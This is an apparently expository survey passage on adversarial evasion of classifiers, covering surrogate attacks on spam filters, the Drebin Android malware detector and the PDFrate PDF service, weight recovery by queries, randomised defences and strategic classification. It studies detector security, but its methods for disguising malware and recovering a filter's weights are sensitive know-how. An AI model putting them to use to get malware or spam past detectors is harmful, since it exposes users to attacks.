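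The table can also be used to check the formula. For the logistic regression with C = 1, an alignment of 0.51 means that a surrogate attack with a budget of 2 should do as well as a perfect-knowledge attack with a budget of about 1. The error rates are 64% for the surrogate attack and 60% for the perfect-knowledge attack. For the ridge classifier with α = 10, the same comparison gives 81% and 83%. Small differences are expected because the alignments are averages and the pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

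### Should the surrogate copy the target's regularisation?

On the digits, an attacker who knew that the defender used C = 100 was better off training the surrogate with a different value of C. The next table gives the error rates for the two support vector machines at a budget of 2.

| | Target with C = 100 | Target with C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with C = 100 | 27% | 11% |
| Surrogate with C = 0.01 | 80% | 70% |
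| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 79% |

Against the weakly regularised target, attacks built on the strongly regularised surrogate succeeded about three times as often as attacks built on the surrogate with the same regularisation setting as the target. The strongly regularised surrogate had an alignment of 0.32 with the target, compared with 0.14 for the other surrogate.

The cause is the noise in the surrogate's own weights. On average, the attacker does best to move against m, the mean of the target's weights over possible training sets, but a surrogate with the same specification gives only a noisy estimate of m. If two classifiers with this specification have an alignment of 0.14, the alignment of m with the target is about √0.14, or 0.37. The surrogate with C = 0.01 came close to this limit because its weights have much less noise, although their mean is somewhat different from m.

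Gubri suggests that regularisation improves the classifier but also helps the attacker. In these results, strong regularisation raises the attack's success from 27% to 70% if the attacker always copies the defender's setting. If the attacker instead uses C = 0.01 against both targets, the attack succeeds less often against the strongly regularised target (70%) than against the less regularised one (80%). A defender therefore gains little from weights that are hard to predict if the attacker knows to regularise its own model strongly.

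Demontis and colleagues recommend strongly regularised surrogates for evasion in general. For each learning algorithm, attacks crafted on the strongly regularised version transferred better on average over a range of linear and non-linear targets, and the differences were statistically significant. They attribute this to the surrogate's loss varying less from one training set to another. With the loss they use, that variance is xᵀV_Ax for a linear classifier, which also determines the uncertainty of the score in Gubri's method.

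The surrogate's sample size had a less consistent effect. With settings still matched, cutting the attacker's data from 5,900 images to 1,180 raised the success rate against the support vector machine with C = 100 from 27% to 52% at a budget of 2. This may be because C multiplies a sum over examples, so the same C amounts to a stronger penalty when there are fewer examples. That can't fully explain the results, because the ridge classifiers became worse surrogates with less data. Their success rates fell from 46% to 27% at α = 1 and from 81% to 63% at α = 10.

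### Android malware

Drebin, the linear detector of Android malware described earlier, is a harder test because it has thousands of yes-or-no features. In their 2017 study, Demontis and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker 30,000 apps each and kept the 10,000 most informative features. Both used a support vector machine with C = 1. At a threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate apps, an attacker with perfect knowledge could lower the detection rate to 60% by changing two features per malicious app.

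They also tested Sec-SVM, a more secure version that limits the size of every weight. The attacker then had to change fifteen features to get the same result. Sec-SVM also held up better than the ordinary version when the attacker worked from a surrogate. But evenly spread weights should make limited knowledge less of a handicap, because an attacker facing many features of similar weight mainly needs to know their signs.

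The study also included a less informed attacker who knew the features but not the learning algorithm. This attacker ranked the features by how much more often they occur in malware than in legitimate apps. For yes-or-no features, this is the difference between the class means, which gives an attack direction without a surrogate classifier. This attack was less effective than one using a surrogate support vector machine, so knowing the algorithm helped the attacker.

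In their 2019 experiments, Demontis and colleagues measured the gap. They again used 30,000 apps for each party, now with 5,000 features, and let the attacker add features but not remove them. They report the share of 1,000 malicious apps that passed as legitimate at a threshold that flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps. The targets below are linear, and each surrogate has the target's specification. Before the attack, 7% to 13% of the malicious apps passed.

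| Target and surrogate | Perfect knowledge, 5 features | Limited knowledge, 5 features | Perfect knowledge, 10 features | Limited knowledge, 10 features | Limited knowledge, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, C = 100 | 98% | 55% | 100% | 83% | 96% |
| Support vector machine, C = 0.01 | 27% | 24% | 56% | 38% | 90% |
| Logistic regression, C = 10 | 84% | 46% | 97% | 74% | 97% |
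| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 57% | 31% | 90% | 60% | 98% |
| Ridge classifier, α = 1 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 68% | 93% |
| Ridge classifier, α = 10 | 34% | 22% | 92% | 45% | 99% |

With 30 added features, an attacker with perfect knowledge reached 95% against the support vector machine with C = 0.01 and 100% against the other classifiers, so the gap between perfect and limited knowledge is at most seven points. The gap is large when the attacker adds fewer features. For example, against the logistic regression with C = 1, adding ten features chosen with a surrogate worked about as well as adding five chosen with the real weights.

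Copying the defender's setting worked better here than on the digits. With ten added features, a surrogate with C = 100 evaded the support vector machine with C = 100 in 83% of cases, as did a logistic regression with C = 1. A surrogate with C = 0.01 evaded it in only 65%. The advice to regularise the surrogate strongly therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know the target's specification. An attacker who knows it would do better to try several settings and test each against other classifiers trained the defender's way on separate data.

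More data also helped the attacker. With 6,000 apps instead of 30,000, all six matched surrogates did worse at both five and ten features. For the support vector machine with C = 100, the success rate with ten features fell from 83% to 56%.

### PDFrate, a non-linear target

The experiments so far do not separate the benefit of knowing the training data from that of knowing the learning algorithm. Šrndić and Laskov came closer in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, which studied PDFrate, an online service that rated PDF files. PDFrate used a nonlinear classifier, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the share of trees that voted "malicious".

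Šrndić and Laskov distinguish knowledge of the features, the training data and the classifier, which gives eight possible scenarios. They tested the four in which the attacker knows the features. Even then, the attacker knew only the 135 of 202 features that had a public description, and could alter just 68. The defender had trained on about 10,000 files, and an attacker without access to them used a collection of the same size from other sources. The researchers disguised 100 malicious files, almost all of which had originally scored 100%, and submitted only the finished versions to the service.

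In the simpler of two attacks, the attacker makes 30 versions of a malicious file, each with as many features as possible of a different legitimate file, and submits the one that the attacker's own classifier rates least suspicious. This lowered PDFrate's median score to 42% when the attacker used different training data and a different type of classifier. The median fell to 37% when the attacker knew that PDFrate was a random forest and knew its settings, and to 28% when the attacker also had its training data. The second attack followed the gradient of a surrogate support vector machine. It lowered the median to 34% when the surrogate was trained on the attacker's own data and to 29% when it was trained on PDFrate's.

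The least informed attack lowered the median score by 58 points. Knowing the type of classifier lowered it by about five more, and knowing the training data by another five to nine. These figures are drops in score, not evasion rates. If PDFrate had blocked every file scoring above 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every case except the simplest attack with the least knowledge.

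The attacker who knew the classifier but not its training data is the closest match to the threat model here, and was badly overconfident. This attacker's own random forest gave the disguised files a median score of 18%, about half the 37% that PDFrate gave them. When the attacker had the real training data, the medians were 29% and 28%, respectively. Random sampling alone can't explain the overconfidence, because the attacker's training data differed systematically from PDFrate's. A support vector machine trained on the attacker's data was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's.

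### Sampling surrogates for neural networks

The idea of a prior over the weights also extends to neural networks, where no simple formula gives the distribution. In *Efficient and transferable adversarial examples from bayesian neural networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) drew many sets of weights from an approximate posterior and used them together as the surrogate. In tests on three image datasets with four existing attacks, this raised success rates by up to 83.2 percentage points, and it worked whether or not the target had the surrogate's architecture.

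The usual alternative is to train several networks independently and attack them all. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Gubri and colleagues reached a success rate of up to 94% using 2.4 exaflops of training computation, compared with 11.6 for such an ensemble.

This success doesn't carry over directly to linear classifiers. Two neural networks trained on the same data usually end up with different weights because training starts from random values, so attacking several at once keeps the attacker from relying on the quirks of one. Retraining a regularised logistic regression on the same data gives the same weights. Posterior draws differ, but in a large sample they scatter around w_A. Attacking their average score means attacking their average weight vector, which is w_A again, with all its errors. The draws would help the attacker only by showing which weights are uncertain,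 so that the perturbation can avoid them.

Averaging surrogates trained on separate samples reduces the error in a linear attack. For the support vector machine with C = 100 on the digits, a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests that averaging the weights of ten surrogates, each trained on 5,900 fresh images, would raise the alignment from 0.14 to about 0.29. In the experiment, a single surrogate with C = 0.01 did slightly better with a tenth of the data.

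None of the experiments above aimed for a chosen success probability α, but an attacker can also use separate samples to estimate a finished perturbation's success probability, for neural networks as well as linear classifiers. The attacker tests the perturbation on new surrogates that were not used to design it. Each surrogate must have the target's specification and be trained on a fresh sample of the same size as the defender's. If the perturbation fools all n surrogates, the attacker can be 95% confident that its success probability is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower limit is 74% for ten surrogates, and raising it to 95% takes 59. For the digits, 59 surrogates would require about 348,000 labelled images.

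## Does keeping the training data secret protect the classifier?

Keeping the training data secret makes evasion harder, but it helps least when the classifier is accurate and similar data are easy to find. An attacker who can query the classifier may not need the training data.

### What secrecy adds to the attacker's costs

An attacker who doesn't know the weights needs a larger budget, as the results on handwritten digits showed, both to make up for errors in estimating them and to add a safety margin. Anything that widens the spread of the weights increases the budget needed for both.

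But that spread also makes the classifier less accurate. The earlier example, with 100 independent features, true weights of 0.1 each and no intercept, shows how closely the spread and the loss of accuracy are linked. In the table, both parties have samples of the same size. The last column compares an attacker who moves along the surrogate's weights with one who knows the target's weights.

| Size of both samples | Variance of each weight | Inputs that the target labels differently from the true weights | Extra length of the perturbation |
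|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.01 | 25% | 100% |
| ten times as large | 0.001 | 10% | 10% |
| a hundred times as large | 0.0001 | 3% | 1% |

The protection lasts longer if the attacker can't collect more data too. If only the defender collects ten times as much data, the extra length falls from 100% to 48%. Collecting even more can't bring it below 41%, because the attacker's errors remain. The defender therefore benefits mainly from the attacker's shortage of similar data, and hiding one particular training set doesn't create that shortage.

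Attackers can often easily get data similar to the training data. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) that surrogate attacks need only the training data, which typically come from public sources. A filter trained on one office's mail is harder to imitate, because a spammer who trains on other people's mail won't discover markers specific to that office, such as the name "george" in the Spambase emails.

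### What queries reveal

The threat model so far has ruled out queries, but attackers who can send inputs to the target and see the labels can measure its weights directly. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a method for linear classifiers with continuous features. The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted input, and changes the blocked input's features one at a time to match the accepted input's until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and a binary search on its value finds a point very close to the decision boundary. From there, the attacker moves this feature by one unit and measures how far each of the others has to move to bring the input back to the boundary.

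If the features of the spam filter with weights (2, 1, −1.5) can take any value, a spammer can work out its boundary from one point on it. Starting at that point, the spammer lowers "prize" by 1, which lowers the score by 2. Raising "free" by 2 brings the input back to the boundary, and so does lowering "meeting" by 1.33. The weights relative to "prize" are therefore 1, 0.5 and −0.75. These are half the real weights, so together with the known boundary point they describe the same boundary.

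The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. If the size of a change is measured by a weighted ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the weighted changes to each feature, the attacker can then find a successful change within any chosen percentage of the smallest one.

The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the weights. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers whose blocked or accepted inputs form a convex set, including all linear ones. If the blocked inputs form the convex set, the attacker only has to test changes to one feature at a time. When every single-feature change of size C leaves the input blocked, so does every combination of changes with a total size of C or less. A binary search over C then finds a successful change close to the smallest possible.

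With D features and L search steps, the search takes at most 2DL queries. For 1,000 features, an initial range of costs that spans a factor of 100, and a tolerance of 10%, L is 6 and the limit is 12,000 queries. In a refined version, the number of queries grows with √L·D instead of L·D. Nelson and colleagues treat the training data and the learning method as irrelevant, because the attack is on a fixed classifier. They also prove that any method needs at least D queries in the worst case. But the classifiers in that proof aren't linear, so an attacker who knows that the target is linear might need fewer.

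The weights are harder to recover when the features are yes-or-no. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. The spammer can still get past the filter by starting from a legitimate email and repeatedly undoing one of its differences from the spam, or replacing two with a single new one, as long as the filter accepts the result. When no such step remains, the email differs from the spam in at most twice as many features as the best possible disguise.

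Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, another name for logistic regression. The simulated spammer knew only some of the words the filters used.

| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Median number of changes | Median ratio to the fewest possible | Median queries |
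|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The number of changes never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer found no word that changed the label. Sending even 10,000 test emails unnoticed is hard, so a limit on queries would be a real obstacle. Fenaux and colleagues consider such limits the main defence against query-based attacks.

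An attacker may not need to choose the queries. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an attacker who sees the trained classifier's labels on ordinary inputs can efficiently learn a close copy. These labels carry information about w_D itself, including the defender's sampling error, which true labels cannot reveal. The guarantee covers only ordinary inputs, so it may not hold for inputs the attacker has altered.

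### Probabilities instead of labels

Exact probabilities reveal much more per query, as a short calculation shows. If a logistic regression gives an input the probability p, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and the intercept. A classifier with D features has D + 1 of these unknowns, so D + 1 suitably chosen queries determine them all. A filter with the 57 Spambase features would need 58 queries.

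For the three-word filter, a spammer could send one email with none of the words and three more, each with a different one of the words. The filter would return probabilities of 11.9%, 50%, 26.9% and 2.9%, which correspond to scores of −2, 0, −1 and −3.5. Subtracting the first score from the other three gives the weights 2, 1 and −1.5. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages hardly helps the defender, since the spammer would still estimate the weights as 1.99, 1.00 and −1.48. Rounding hides more when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, because many different scores then give the same rounded value.

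An attacker who already has a surrogate may need only two exact probabilities from the target, at x and at x + δ. From these the attacker can compute the target's score s at x and the change w·δ. If the change is in the right direction and the features can vary continuously, multiplying δ by slightly more than |s|/|w·δ| is certain to evade the classifier. In the first section's example of a retrained filter, the email scored 2.4 and the spammer's edit lowered the score by 2.3, so an edit 5% larger would have been enough. The spammer still knows almost nothing about the training data but no longer needs a prior to choose the intensity.

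### Drawing the weights once or for every input

The defender can also create uncertainty deliberately by choosing among several classifiers at random. With a secret training set, chance determines the weights only once, so a given altered email either always gets through or never does, and an attacker can gradually learn the weights through queries. If the defender instead draws a new weight vector for each input, the same email may get through on one attempt and fail on another.

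For a single attempt without feedback, the attacker has the same chance of success whether the classifier's weights are fixed or drawn afresh for each email. Suppose that chance is 20% and the spammer sends ten copies of the email. With fixed weights, the chance that at least one copy arrives is still 20%, because either all of them arrive or none do. With fresh draws, it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The expected number of delivered copies is two in both cases, but an attacker who needs only one success would prefer fresh draws.

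Choosing a classifier at random for each input makes the defender harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li consider two classifiers that disagree on a fraction Δ of ordinary inputs, with the defender using the first with probability p. An attacker who fits the best single classifier from the same families will mispredict the label at a rate of Δ·min(p, 1 − p), however many labels the attacker sees. Vorobeychik and Li also ran tests on Enron emails, training two classifiers on separate subsets of the features and switching between them at random. This made copying less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike. Keeping the training data secret also helps less as the amount of data grows, for the same reason.

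In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker evades one of the two classifiers. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and otherwise succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The defender then does best to choose between the two with equal probability, whatever their error rates, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Since Δ can't exceed the sum of the error rates, two classifiers with 5% errors can't reduce the attacker's success below 95%. An attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers always succeeds. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once, the defender usually does best to use only the more accurate classifier.

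The 95% figure is too high for small perturbations. Δ measures disagreement on ordinary inputs, but an altered input often lies near a decision boundary, where classifiers disagree more. The weakly regularised support vector machines for 8s and 9s had error rates of at most about 3%, so two of them could disagree on no more than about 6% of the original images. But with a budget of 2, attacks that always fooled the surrogate fooled the target only 27% of the time.

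Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, make a stronger case for fresh draws. They model a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, and show that no deterministic classifier is optimal against every attack. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case guarantee. The earlier one-feature example shows how this can happen, since an attacker can always fool either classifier used alone but can fool a fair coin toss between them only half the time. The defender has to sample one classifier for each input, because a majority vote would produce a single deterministic classifier again.

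On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the mixture of neural networks was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). These figures depend on the strength of the attack. Gradient attacks on a mixture can miss perturbations that would work, as the earlier comparison with ARC showed, so the mixture's real accuracy under attack may be lower than 55%.

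### When disclosure helps the defender

Research on strategic classification considers people who spend money or effort changing their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Some of them, unlike spammers, deserve that decision, so the defender may gain by telling them something about the classifier.

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give everyone the same prior over the possible classifiers. The defender can announce a set H that contains the real one. A lender might say, for example, that it ignores collateral. People drop the classifiers outside H, rescale the remaining probabilities and choose new features x′ to maximise

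u(x′) = P[h(x′) = 1 | h ∈ H] − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of changing x to x′. Gubri's attacker fixes the success probability and minimises the perturbation, while these people choose both together. In the earlier example where a perturbation of length ε succeeds with probability Φ(2 − 1/ε), a cost of 0.1 per unit of length leads to a length of about 1.35 and a success probability of 90%.

Finding the best response can be hard. Cohen and colleagues assume a routine that takes a set of classifiers and a label for each, then finds the point with those labels that takes the least effort to reach. For n arbitrary classifiers, a person may have to call this routine about 2ⁿ/√n times, even with two features. For linear classifiers with d features, O(nᵈ) calls are enough, one for each region between the decision boundaries. This is practical only when d is small.

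In one of their examples, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those at 1.9 or above are qualified. People will raise their score to get accepted if the increase needed is less than 1. If the defender announces its threshold, its best choice is 2. Everyone above 1 then moves up to 2, so the 45% of people between 1 and 1.9 are wrongly accepted and accuracy is 55%.

Suppose the threshold is still 2, but people think it is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Anyone who starts below 1.8 and moves will stop at 1.8, because going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 and add only 0.1 to the chance of acceptance. Someone who starts above 1.8 will find moving to 2 worth the cost only if they start above 1.9. Only the qualified reach 2, and accuracy rises to 100%.

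The defender in the paper achieves this by announcing that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2. But people already believed that, so saying nothing would have worked equally well, and the example shows only that full disclosure can hurt. A small change to the example makes partial disclosure better than both silence and full disclosure. Suppose people initially give probability 0.5 to a threshold of 1, 0.45 to 1.8 and 0.05 to 2. If the defender says nothing, moving to 2 is worthwhile only for people who start above 1.95. The qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 stay where they are, the defender rejects them, and accuracy is 97.5%. The same announcement rules out the threshold of 1, which restores the beliefs in the original example and raises accuracy to 100%.

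Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, even when a single score describes each person. Cohen and colleagues give efficient solutions for uniform priors.

### The price of opacity

Full disclosure can also be better than secrecy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) introduced the "price of opacity", which is the defender's error rate when the classifier is hidden minus the error rate when it is public. In the paper's model, people estimate a hidden classifier from examples of its past decisions.

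Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero, that people above zero are qualified, and that everyone is willing to move by up to t. The defender expects this and sets a high threshold T, between t/2 and t. If people slightly underestimate T, the price of opacity is

Φ(T/σ) − Φ((t − T)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For σ = 1, t = 2 and T = 1.8, disclosure lets in everyone above −0.2, and the error rate is 7.9%. If people instead believe that the threshold is 1.79, those who move stop just short of the real one. The defender then wrongly rejects every qualified person below 1.8, or 46.4% of the population. The price of opacity is 38.5 percentage points.

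The loss is so large because people treat their estimate as exact. If they added a safety margin, as Gubri's attacker does, many of them would be accepted. Secrecy also does less harm when few of the people who alter their inputs deserve to succeed, as with spam.

Disclosure gives a lower error rate than secrecy if secrecy changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the defender would misclassify under disclosure. Even if secrecy corrects all of those mistakes, every other changed decision is a new mistake, so secrecy adds more mistakes than it corrects.

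### The value of hiding a defence

Fenaux and colleagues measured what a defender gains by hiding whether a neural network's training included a defence against adversarial examples. They tested nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers. On average, attackers did best when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. With one attack on CIFAR-10, for example, defended targets had an error rate of 29% when the surrogate was also defended and 16% when it wasn't.

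The study then compared a game in which the attacker learns the defender's choice with one in which both choose at the same time. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but it raised the target's error rate by only 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 but added 0.18 points on ImageNet. Differences this small could depend on which models the study included.

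Hiding whether the model is defended has a small effect because a defended model is usually the better choice, and an attacker can guess that the defender is using one. Secrecy helps only if the defender sometimes uses an undefended model, which it should do 21.5% of the time in one of the games. Whether the model is defended is part of its specification, so these results don't measure the value of hiding training data.

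### What an attack reveals about the attacker

The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's estimate w_A. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proposes a way to infer this estimate, the attacker's objective and the limits on the perturbation from observed attacks. The method searches for a hypothetical attacker whose best perturbations match the observed ones.

For linear targets, they prove that an observed attack can't identify the attacker. If the defender fixes any two of the three components, some choice of the third makes the observed perturbation optimal. The attack is even more ambiguous if the attacker allows for uncertainty. A spammer who leaves the word "free" unchanged may think its weight is small or may be unsure of its weight. Observing more attacks often doesn't help in the linear setting, because the best perturbation can be the same for every input.

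In the experiments, the inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks on linear models almost perfectly, but the defender often learned little about w_A. On one set of handwritten digits, the recovery score was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 1 means an exact answer and 0 means no improvement on the defender's initial guess. Even so, a defence trained against the inferred attacker achieved 95–97% of the improvement possible with the real attacker's details, and 89–100% across three datasets with linear models. The possible improvement was small, however. On the digits, it was a 0.065 increase in the probability that the model assigned to the correct class.

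The method requires both the original input and the altered one, and a spam filter normally sees only the altered email. A defender who has both can also run a simpler check by measuring the angle between δ and w_D. Under the ordinary ℓ₂ attack, δ is parallel to w_A, so this angle shows how accurate the attacker's estimate is. For the support vector machines with C = 100 on the 8s and 9s, a surrogate trained on separate data would give a cosine of about 0.14, ignoring the sign. A cosine close to 1 would suggest that the weights have leaked or that the attacker has recovered them through queries.
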